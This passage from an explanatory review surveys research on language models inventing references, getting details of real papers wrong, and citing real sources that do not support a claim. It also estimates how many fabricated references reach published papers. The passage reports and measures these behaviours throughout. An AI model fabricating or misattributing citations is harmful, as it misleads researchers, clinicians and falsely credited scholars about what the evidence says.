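The Spanish study also ran the assistant in the background when doctors could not see it. When its main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors who saw the suggestion gave the same diagnosis, as did 38.8% of those who did not see it. The difference was not statistically significant. Much of the agreement therefore did not come from automation bias, since a misleading case can lead a doctor and a model to the same wrong diagnosis. Studies that count every match with a wrong suggestion as over-reliance will overestimate how often over-reliance occurs.

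Clinicians also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. The CORA study's counts imply that for 61 of the physicians' 128 wrong final answers, they kept their own wrong answer when CORA was right. For only 17 did they replace a right answer with CORA's wrong one. The physicians would have scored 87.5% by copying CORA every time, instead of the 82.6% they achieved. Copying would be risky outside the study, where questions have no answer options and the library may not contain the relevant evidence.

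In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 trial in working clinics, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which a model had issued its most serious alert about a clinician's notes. They rated 91.8% of the model's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 28.4% of cases.

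## How often do chatbots invent or misuse references?

The citations that misled physicians in the CORA study came from real guidelines and a real textbook. Chatbots can also cite works that do not exist. In tests without web search, the share of references that are fabricated ranges from almost none for some recent models to 98% for a very small one. Other references are to real papers but list the wrong authors, or are correct in every detail but do not support the sentence that cites them.

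### A finding that expired

For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and searched for each work cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and 18% when it ran on GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure matches the lower end of the range that Rao and Callison-Burch give in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026).

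Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models, including the 55% result. They repeated each original setup on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the effect by model release date, then divided the line's value at the end of September 2026 by the original effect. A ratio of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has gone. They class a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the effect remains.

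If the effect is the percentage of fake citations, a finding of 55% would expire once the trend line fell below 11%, a fifth of the original figure. At 8%, the finding would count as expired, even though about one citation in twelve would still be fake. Queen and Zou also point out that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some models.

The finding that models fabricate citations was among the 22 that had expired. Given Walters and Wilder's prompts and apparently no web search, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely cited a fake work, but some other models still did. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, Turner (2026) describes the rate for the best current models as at or approaching zero. The finding that models hallucinate about niche subjects was among another 17 that had only weakened. A model may therefore be reliable on well-known works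 but still invent obscure ones.

### The 26-model test

A September 2026 test by Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, reported in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, seems to contradict this. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it. The models had to give the title, authors, journal, year and an identifier (a DOI or PubMed number that leads to the paper's record). Any real paper was acceptable, even if it was not the one removed.

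The researchers searched for every title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four had it. This could misclassify a real work that no index covers, but probably not often, because the search did find 548 real works from outside biomedicine. The results cover 24,518 responses:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | 55.4% |
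| Real paper with a working identifier | 30.9% |
| Real paper with a wrong or missing identifier | 12.0% |
| Model declined to answer | 1.7% |

Fifty of the 69 removed references were fabrications that had been published. Topaz and colleagues tested whether the same passage would lead a model to produce the same fake, and it rarely did. The new titles bore little resemblance to the published ones, and the identifiers matched in only 0.1% of cases. The models seem to have invented most of their fakes instead of repeating ones from their training text, so a blacklist of known fakes would catch few new ones.

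### Why the two results differ

The models' ages explain part of the gap. The 26 models came out between March 2023 and May 2026, with only five released in 2026. Those five fabricated 35.3% of their references, and all are older than GPT-6.1 Sol.

Fabrication rates also varied widely around the 35.3% average. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated references in 10.2% of its responses. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier more than 75% of the time, so each fabricated references in less than 25% of responses. If the five models contributed similar numbers of responses, the other two must have averaged about 60% or more.

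Where the test included models of several sizes from one developer, the smallest also produced the fewest real papers with working identifiers. The rate was 13.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 34.6% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 2.2% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Ministral 3B, the worst of the 26 models, fabricated 98.4% of its references and never gave a real paper with a working identifier. An average over many small models is a poor guide to the large ones behind the best-known chatbots.

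The prompts were also very different. A model writing a literature review can choose to cite famous papers, which appear in many reference lists in its training text. But a model filling a gap in a passage needs a paper on one narrow point. For some of the 50 passages that had carried a fake reference, there may be no suitable paper, and the model's best answer would be that it doesn't know of one.

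An experiment by Fan and colleagues (2026) fits this explanation. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the researchers asked models 350 short questions, some about things that do not exist and others about niche subjects such as rarely cited papers. The models tended not to answer questions about the invented subjects but hallucinated far more often on the niche ones. The researchers think models have seen fragments of niche information, which are enough to prompt an answer but not enough to get it right.

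Web search probably does not explain the gap, since neither test seems to have used it. Its apparent absence also limits how far either test's results apply to chatbots that search before answering.

Individual models are harder to compare when some decline to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, on the grounds that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details. When it answered, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered almost every time, and 13.0% of its references were fabricated.

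Whether Opus 4.8's caution was worthwhile depends on how much damage a fake reference does. Per 100 requests, Opus 4.8 gave about 38 real references and 10 fakes, while Sonnet 4.5 gave at least 84 real ones and 13 fakes. If a real reference earns one point and a refusal earns none, Opus 4.8 scores higher only if each fake loses more than about 17 points. A researcher who checks every reference would find Sonnet 4.5 more useful. One who checks nothing might prefer Opus 4.8, although the difference of three fakes per 100 is within the test's margin of error.

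### More reasoning before the answer

GPT-5.5 has a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) tested whether more effort leads to better references. The researchers gave the model the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 1,000 papers published between 1999 and 2021. They asked it for 20 relevant references for each paper, once at low effort and once at high effort. The model could not search the web.

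The researchers then looked for each reference in bibliographic databases. At low effort, 78.3% had a close match on title and authors, compared with 84.8% at high effort. The share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%, and the rest were near matches. Verification rates rose in every field of research, by 1.8 to 12.0 percentage points.

Some unmatched references may be real, because the databases are incomplete. Mobini and colleagues also note that high effort may have led the model to choose highly cited papers that are easier to find in databases. If so, some of the improvement came from choosing safer references rather than from recalling the same papers better. The two lists for a paper did differ considerably, and on average only about a third of the low-effort references were verified and also appeared in the high-effort list.

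GPT-5.5 can also show a summary of its reasoning. At high effort, these summaries more often mentioned uncertainty or checking details such as authors and titles. But within each effort setting, lists with more careful-sounding summaries were not consistently more accurate. The model had no database to consult, so any "checking" cannot have involved looking up a paper.

This experiment also helps with the earlier conflict, because GPT-5.5 was one of the 26 models. Topaz and colleagues' figures imply that it fabricated 13% to 24% of its biomedical references, compared with the 6.8% to 12.4% that had no match here, where the model could choose any relevant papers. The teams used different matching rules, though, and the gap would shrink if some of the near matches were also fabricated.

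| Test | Models | Task | Fabricated or not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | Write short literature reviews | 55% |
| Queen and Zou | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The same | Rare |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models, 2023 to 2026 | Fill a gap in a biomedical passage | 55.4% |
| Topaz and colleagues | The five models from 2026 | The same | 35.3% |
| Mobini and colleagues | GPT-5.5, low effort | List 20 references for a paper | 12.4% |
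| Mobini and colleagues | GPT-5.5, high effort | The same | 6.8% |

### Real papers with wrong details

A model may cite a real paper but get its details wrong. In the 26-model test, references with working identifiers had the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8% of the time, but the right authors only 51.7% of the time. When the author list was wrong, the model had typically named the first author correctly and invented the others. The scoring was strict about names and their order but accepted lists shortened with "et al."

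Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave a real paper with a working identifier about 77% of the time, but Opus 4.6 named the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet 4.5 in 28.7%. Even Opus 4.6, the best of the 26 models on this measure, got every detail right in only 54.6% of its responses.

A false co-author usually does less damage than a nonexistent paper, because a reader can still find the work by its title. A wrong identifier can be more confusing. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart but the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. A reader who looked up the number might conclude that the heart study did not exist.

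Chatbots that can search the web can still get reference details wrong. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) had three mid-2025 chatbots with web search (ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Flash) look for literature on eight research projects. Of the references they gave, 3% were fabricated and another 64% were real papers with at least one wrong detail, such as the year or a link. When the researchers repeated one project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, they found neither kind of error. However, one project is a small test. If 5% of a model's references were faulty, a list of 50 would still be free of errors about 8% of the time.

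The chatbots also suggested papers that were real but irrelevant. Of all the papers that either Gemini or the human experts found, 31% were Gemini suggestions that the experts judged irrelevant. For ChatGPT Deep Research, the figure was 6%.

Rao and Callison-Burch made the task easier by identifying each paper for the models. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and at least the first author of each of 931 papers, switched on web search and asked for a complete entry in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. The models got 83.6% of individual fields right, but only 50.9% of entries were entirely correct.

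If errors fell at random across an entry's eight or nine fields, only about a fifth of entries would be entirely correct. The actual share was higher, so the errors must cluster. Rao and Callison-Burch found some entries with the wrong author, title and venue, as though the model had described another paper, and others with a single wrong field.

Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that the models rely heavily on what they learned in training, even when they can search. Slow indexing is probably another cause, because a search tool cannot return papers that are not yet in its index. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for 2026, even though its training data ended before either group was published.

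### Web search and unsupported claims

A reference with perfect details can still be an unsupported citation. Fan and colleagues measured this separately in Halluhard, a benchmark of 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-up questions. They counted a reference error when the cited source did not exist, and a content error when the source did not support the claim. The Decoder gives these results for the research questions:

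| Model | Reference errors | Content errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 without web search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

When Opus 4.5 could search, its reference errors fell by 82% and its content errors by 65%. The Decoder writes that content errors fell much less, which is true in proportion, but they fell more in percentage points (54.4 compared with 31.6). Many unsupported claims remained because there were so many to begin with.

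If both rates cover the same claims, at least 22.5% (29.5 minus 7) of the claims Opus 4.5 made with search cited a real source that did not support them. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the figure is at least 45.2%. The two models were almost equally good at citing sources that exist, so a reader who only checked that the links worked would have seen little difference between them.

These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers designed the benchmark to be hard for future models as well as current ones. Outside programming, hallucinations became more common in later turns of a conversation, apparently because a model builds on its own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later.

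GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both from late 2025, fabricated almost no citations. This is weak evidence that their content errors have fallen as far, because Queen and Zou were testing a finding about whether the cited works exist.

### How a real source can fail to support a claim

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sort unsupported citations into nine types. Annotators created most of the errors in their collection on purpose, so it does not show how common each type is. But the researchers also found published examples of eight types, with the ninth reserved for errors that fit nowhere else. Five of the eight are fairly easy to see once the two texts are side by side:

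| Type of error | What the citing paper claims | What the cited paper contains |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | A protein did not appear in the gut of certain mice | The protein was most abundant in the colon |
| Wrong number | 32% of patients dropped out before treatment | An average of 23% died early or dropped out |
| Wrong subject | Diabetic macular oedema is a leading cause of blindness | Diabetic retinopathy is the leading cause |
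| Partial evidence | High body mass index raises the risk of heart disease, stroke and cancer | Data on heart disease and stroke only |
| No evidence | Organic materials are useful in electronics | A study of moth pheromones |

A fault in the system that resolves DOIs led thousands of unrelated papers to cite the moth study. A reader would notice the mistake from the title alone.

Another of their examples is much harder to catch. One paper reported holding three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies", and cited a review of 220 papers that had used focus groups. The review exists and does cover the number of focus groups that researchers hold, so someone who checked the title would probably be satisfied.

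The text of the review gives a mean of 8.4 focus groups per study, a median of 5 and a range from 1 to 96. Three is below both the mean and the median, so the review does not show that three groups is typical. More importantly, it does not recommend any number. It describes what other researchers did and notes that many of them reported their sample sizes poorly. The citation presents this description of common practice as advice, and a reader would discover the error only by looking for the recommendation in the review.

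The review team later objected, "In no part of our study did we recommend specific sample sizes." They examined 205 articles citing the review and found that 50.7% presented its descriptive findings as recommendations.

Liu and colleagues label this case "over-specific", their term for a citation that states a general finding too narrowly. "No evidence" would arguably fit as well, since the review contains no recommendation. Their annotators also sometimes disagreed about the type of error. Agreement was 0.63 on one part of the collection and 0.76 on the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

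Researchers misreported sources before they had chatbots. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of medical journals by Jergas and Baethge, which estimated that 25.4% of citations misreported their source and that 11.9% did so seriously. Estimates from individual studies ranged from 6.7% to more than 80%. Opus 4.5's 29.5% with web search is close to the overall estimate, but the tasks and the definitions of an error were different. A fair comparison would require researchers and chatbots to answer the same questions and the same experts to check both sets of citations.

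## How many fabricated references reach published papers?

A reference invented by a chatbot does little damage if the author or an editor removes it before publication. Two studies from May 2026 tried to count the ones that remain in published papers. One found 4,046 in about three years of biomedical papers. The other estimated 146,932 in 2025 alone, across four large collections of papers. For the one collection that both studies cover, their rates of fabricated references differ about twentyfold.

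### The *Lancet* audit

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked about 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The papers dated from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 and contained 125.6 million references.

The team kept only the 97.1 million references (77%) that had a PubMed number. Software compared each reference with the PubMed record for its number, and those that did not match went through several filters. The first removed mismatches caused by the software misreading the text. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then set aside references that looked like careless versions of real titles. For example, one paper cited "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", probably a shortened form of a real title about people with intellectual disabilities.

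Finally, the team searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four had it, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under another number.

A check of published papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one in 24,000 of the references checked was fabricated, and about one in 880 papers contained at least one. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

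The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers also rose, from about four in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, according to the letter. This differs from the number of papers affected, because one paper can contain several fakes. One in 277 papers is about 36 per 10,000, so the affected papers in early 2026 had an average of 1.6 fakes each. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault?"), a Chinese article on retractions, confuse the two counts and report that 57 in 10,000 papers are affected.

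Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and found that the system was right about 91% of them. Roughly 360 of the 4,046 may therefore be real works or ordinary errors. If the system makes such mistakes at a steady rate, they make up a larger share of the small 2023 count than of later counts, and the true rise is steeper than the counts show. The reviewers did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed.

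The audit also doesn't show where the fabricated references came from. Some may come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the same two authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total, on subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics and the gut microbiome.

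People also cited untraceable works before ChatGPT existed. *GhostCite* (2026) gives the example of a 2022 computer security paper that cites "Heimdallr" as a 2021 conference paper, although the conference proceedings contain no such paper. A database search cannot distinguish this kind of fake from one that a chatbot invented.

### The estimate for four repositories

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in another 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers came from three preprint repositories: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The rest were a 10% random sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. The data cover January 2020 to August 2025.

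The researchers looked up each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove entries that did not seem to be academic works, and extracted the remaining titles again more carefully. These steps reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, and a Google Scholar search reduced it further.

Many of the references still unmatched were real, so the researchers did not try to identify individual fakes. Instead, they used the unmatched rate from before chatbots arrived as a baseline and counted only the excess as fabricated. For example, if 1% of references had been unmatched every year until 2022 and 1.3% in 2025, they would attribute the extra 0.3 percentage points to hallucination.

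By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, or about 12,700 hallucinated references that month. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 for all of 2025 by assuming that the trend continued through the last four months. PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the August total, and its count appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample.

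A baseline corrects well for human error, as long as people misprint titles about as often as they used to. It also corrects for fakes from paper mills, but only up to their level before 2023. If paper mills have grown since then, their extra fakes count as hallucinations, and so does any increase in citations of real works that the databases do not cover.

Separate evidence suggests that chatbots are a major cause. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts had more signs of AI writing also had more excess unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern held for individual papers. This correlation leaves about four-fifths of the variation between subfields unexplained.

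Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound. They checked only titles, so they missed references that attach invented authors to a real title. They also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so a fake that other authors had copied could pass as real.

### Why the two results differ

| | *Lancet* audit | Four-repository estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Open-access biomedical papers | Preprints from three repositories, plus a sample of biomedical papers |
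| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | January 2020 to August 2025 |
| References without a PubMed number | Excluded | Included if they appear to be academic works |
| Sign of fabrication | Title missing from four databases | More unmatched titles than before chatbots |
| Human error | Filtered out case by case | Subtracted through the baseline |
| Paper mills | Included in the count | Subtracted up to their earlier level |
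| Result | 4,046 in just over three years | 146,932 in 2025 |

The choice of papers explains little of the gap, because both studies cover PubMed Central. For that archive alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years.

In the last quarter of 2025, the *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The average paper had 39 references with a PubMed number, so about one in 7,700 of the references checked was fabricated, compared with one in 370 (0.27%) in the other study.

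The audit's exclusion of references without PubMed numbers could account for much of this. A work that does not exist has no number of its own, so if a publisher adds the numbers by looking up each title, a fake will often end up without one and the audit will exclude it. Topaz and colleagues describe the excluded references as mostly websites, books and other works that PubMed doesn't index, but some could be fakes.

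At a rate of 0.27%, roughly 1,370 of the 508,000 or so references in ten thousand papers would be fabricated. The *Lancet* method found 51, but it excluded the papers' references without a PubMed number, of which there are about 115,000. If a little over 1% of those were fabricated, the exclusion would explain the whole gap. Nobody seems to have checked a sample of them, which would take fairly little work.

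The larger estimate could also be too high. In January 2026, a researcher reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. İlter (2026) withdrew that result in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, after reading the same papers' reference lists from their source files. Only 13 of 9,012 checkable references (0.14%) were fabricated. Most of the citations reported as untraceable were real works whose details the software had garbled when it extracted text from PDFs.

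This problem affects Zhao and colleagues' study much less, because they took most of their references from source files or structured records, and their baseline would already include any steady rate of garbling. Still, the surveys' rate of 0.14% is well below their 0.39% for arXiv, even though the surveys were about AI, where authors presumably use chatbots a lot. Fifty papers are too few to settle the matter, particularly since two of them contained 11 of the 13 fake references.

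The *Lancet* figure is best treated as a minimum, because it counts only references that the team could not find by title. The larger figure is a more complete estimate, but it holds only if nothing else has changed since 2022. Neither study proves that a language model produced any particular reference, as Badalova and Mayr (2026) point out in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. They also cite an analysis in *Nature* suggesting that AI may have put invalid references into tens of thousands of publications from 2025.

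### Counts from computing conferences

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of three computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). Software flagged 2,950 papers with a reference it could not match. The researchers checked these papers by hand and found a hallucinated reference in only 295 of them, or one in ten.

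The number of affected papers rose from 20 (0.28%) in 2024 to 275 (2.59%) in 2025. At EMNLP, the last of the six events, the share was 3.7%. The true numbers may be higher, because the software followed up only citations that mentioned the field's own conferences or arXiv. But Sakai and colleagues also counted references that resembled a real paper but had at least two wrong details, such as the authors and the venue. The *Lancet* audit would have classed some of these as errors, not fabrications.

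The organisers of ACL 2026 checked accepted papers just before publication. According to ACL, more than 100 of them cited literature that did not exist. These papers had passed peer review, but the organisers rejected them, so their fabricated references did not reach the proceedings.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and found 100 hallucinated citations in 53 of them. Three to five reviewers had assessed each paper. GPTZero sells detection software, so it has an interest in finding fakes, but its staff checked each flagged citation.

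Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, searched for hallucinated references in computing education papers published since 2021. They found 30 in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the largest conference in their data, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one.

They began with 464 suspicious references, and all but 30 were false alarms or ordinary mistakes. Of those 30, 13 were wholly invented. The other 17 had a real title but false details, always including at least one invented or misattributed author. A search by title alone would not have caught these 17, which supports Zhao and colleagues' view that their own method misses some hallucinations.

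| Papers | Share affected at first | Share affected later |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers (Topaz and colleagues) | 0.04% in 2023 | 0.36% in early 2026 |
| Three computational linguistics conferences (Sakai and colleagues) | 0.28% in 2024 | 2.59% in 2025 |
| NeurIPS (*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*) | – | 1.1% in 2025 |
| SIGCSE Technical Symposium (Denny and colleagues) | 3 papers in 2025 | 2.3% in 2026 |

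Conference papers in computing seem to be several times as likely as biomedical papers to contain fabricated references. Heavier use of chatbots is one likely reason. Some of the difference also comes from the methods, because the conference studies were not limited to references with a PubMed number, and two of the three counted references with a real title but false details.

### Who cites nonexistent works

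Most papers with fabricated references contain only a few. In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers (91%) had one or two. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on arXiv, where the share of papers with a few unmatched references grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half of their references unmatched grew by 0.1. They attribute this to authors asking a chatbot for sources, getting a mixture of real and invented ones, and adding some without checking. A manuscript written entirely by a chatbot would probably contain more fabricated references.

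Hallucinated references were most common in the social sciences and computer science, and among single authors and small teams. Papers with hallucinated references also tended to have a less experienced last author (in many fields, the senior researcher). On arXiv, these last authors had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors of comparable papers. The difference was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central.

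By 2025, these less experienced authors were publishing about as much as the others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI tools let inexperienced or careless researchers produce many inaccurate papers. They may be right, but people who were new to research in 2022 would usually publish more by 2025 anyway, and the comparison matched papers by field and date, not career stage.

Prestigious journals also publish fabricated references. In PubMed Central, journals in the top tenth by scientific impact had the lowest rates of fabricated references, and those in the bottom tenth had the highest. In the groups between them, rates varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern, so a journal's standing does little to predict the risk in any one paper.

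### Who receives false credit

A chatbot often attributes an invented paper to a real scholar in the right field. One reference in the computing education study had the correct title of a paper about AI code generation, but credited it to three prominent researchers who did not write it.

Zhao and colleagues matched the names in hallucinated arXiv references to real researchers and compared them with researchers credited in real references from the same field and month. The falsely credited researchers had 69% more publications and 58% more citations, and were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names. These differences apply only to names that matched a real researcher. Names in hallucinated references were 22% less likely than others to match a real profile, often because the name was invented too.

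La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) describes a preliminary study that found 1,655 records crediting academic works to people who apparently do not exist.

The real references in affected papers also leaned towards prominent authors. If chatbots suggested many of these, they could affect who gets cited much more than the fake references alone do, since real references far outnumber fake ones. However, authors who know a field less well might cite its best-known names without a chatbot's help.

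Scholars rarely learn that someone has credited them with work they did not do. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports an exception, in which the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to six scholars in March 2026 to apologise for an article that had falsely cited them and to tell them it had been retracted. One of the six, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, suspects that most such citations are never discovered.

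### How many survive moderation and peer review

arXiv moderators screen submissions before posting them but do not systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators evidently rejected many of these manuscripts for other faults that tend to accompany fake references. But they accept far more manuscripts than they reject, and an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references were still posted.

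Journals removed few of the remaining fabricated references. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The figure for references that are actually fabricated could be somewhat lower, because some unmatched references are real works missing from the databases, and authors have no reason to delete those.

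Multiplying the two percentages would not give a valid overall survival rate, because they come from different repositories. The 85.3% also covers only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it excludes any cases where an editor caught fabricated references and rejected the paper, and no other journal took it.

### Retractions and papers left uncorrected

In July 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) retracted a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain, nine months after publishing it. According to 李 and 梅, the two authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references and had not checked the output. Most of the dozen or so references in the commentary could not be found in public databases. The authors had also broken the journal's rules by using AI to generate a figure, which was another ground for retraction.

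*Medical journal publishes a letter on AI with a fake reference*, from Retraction Watch, reports a similar case in *Intensive Care Medicine*. As in the previous case, the authors said they had started with the PubMed numbers of works they meant to cite, and that AI had produced the fakes while converting those numbers into a reference list. The journal retracted the letter. A model without access to PubMed has to recall the paper from training and may invent one instead, even though converting a number into a reference looks like a clerical task.

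The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper on AI in the pharmaceutical industry in May 2026. Retraction Watch (2026) reports that the author, a high school student, had used generative AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" and had not verified them. The retraction notice, reprinted in Information for Practice's *Retraction*, cites evidence of peer review manipulation as a reason for the retraction, so the case is poor evidence that honest peer review fails to catch fake references.

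The same journal retracted another article with fake references that July, after a paper in *Bioethics* exposed it, according to *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (Leiter, 2026). The retracted article's author had claimed to work for the French anti-doping agency, but apparently nobody could find evidence of this on the agency's website.

Cases like these are rare. ThePrint quotes Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, as saying that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected, which leaves about 45 with a correction or retraction. According to *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), an interview with Topaz, that figure dates from the audit. Many of the papers were then only months old, and their editors may not have known of the problem, so the figure does not measure how journals respond once someone tells them. A repeat count in 2027 would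 be more informative. People disagree about whether a single fake reference should lead to retraction.

### Later papers and clinical guidelines

Fabricated references have begun to spread from one paper to another. The *Lancet* team found a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated. In a statement quoted by HealthDay, Topaz says some of the fakes "are already being cited by other papers". Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that exist only as entries in papers' reference lists. An author who finds such an entry may take it as confirmation that the work is real. Sakai and colleagues warn that some authors may have copied fakes from Google Scholar or reference software without using a chatbot themselves.

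Zhao and colleagues also fear that future models will learn fabricated references from the papers they are trained on. The 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested rarely reproduced published fabricated references, but that could change if these references are copied more widely.

Review articles are a particular concern because doctors and guideline writers often rely on them. CIDRAP gives a rate of 16.7 per 10,000 for reviews, 57% higher than the 10.6 for other papers. These must be rates of affected papers, not fabricated references, because the averages for all papers in the audit were 11.4 affected papers and 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000. Reviews also have longer reference lists, so if a review cites at least 57% more works than an ordinary paper, its individual references may be no more likely to be fabricated.

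No one has yet shown that fabricated references affect clinical guidelines. Topaz said in a Columbia University press release that the discovery "directly impacts patients", because clinicians base treatment on guidelines. But the audit counted references in journal papers. It did not examine guidelines or identify any recommendation that rested on a nonexistent study.

It would be hard for a fabricated trial to get into a careful systematic review, the kind guideline panels prefer, because reviewers need the full text of each trial to extract its results. A fake reference is more likely to appear in a narrative review, where an author may attach it to a claim made in passing. A guideline panel could then repeat the claim and cite the review. Checking the panel's references would not reveal the problem, because the review is real.

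Even then, the harm would depend on whether the claim was false. A fake reference attached to a well-established fact misleads readers about the evidence but might not change anyone's treatment. The audits did not measure how many fakes support a paper's main conclusion. Researchers could start to test the fear about guidelines by tracing a sample of recommendations back through the reviews they cite.

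### Does the rise continue?

The most recent figures mostly show an increase. Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026) reports on an investigation by the Dutch weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* and Utrecht University, which examined more than 136,000 scientific articles. The share containing a nonexistent reference rose from one in 1,400 in 2023 to one in 200 in 2026. The rate in the *Lancet* audit also rose, from 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025 to 56.9 in early 2026. Growth was slower than before, but seven weeks of data are too few to establish that the rise is levelling off.

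In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested in its headline that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". This is plausible as a forecast, since the best recent models rarely invent references when they write short literature reviews, but it does not fit the published record up to mid-2026.

Better models will take time to affect published papers. Topaz and colleagues put the usual time from submission to publication at 100 to 200 days, so most biomedical papers written with models from autumn 2026 will appear in 2027. Authors also keep using older and smaller models, which invent far more references than the best ones do.

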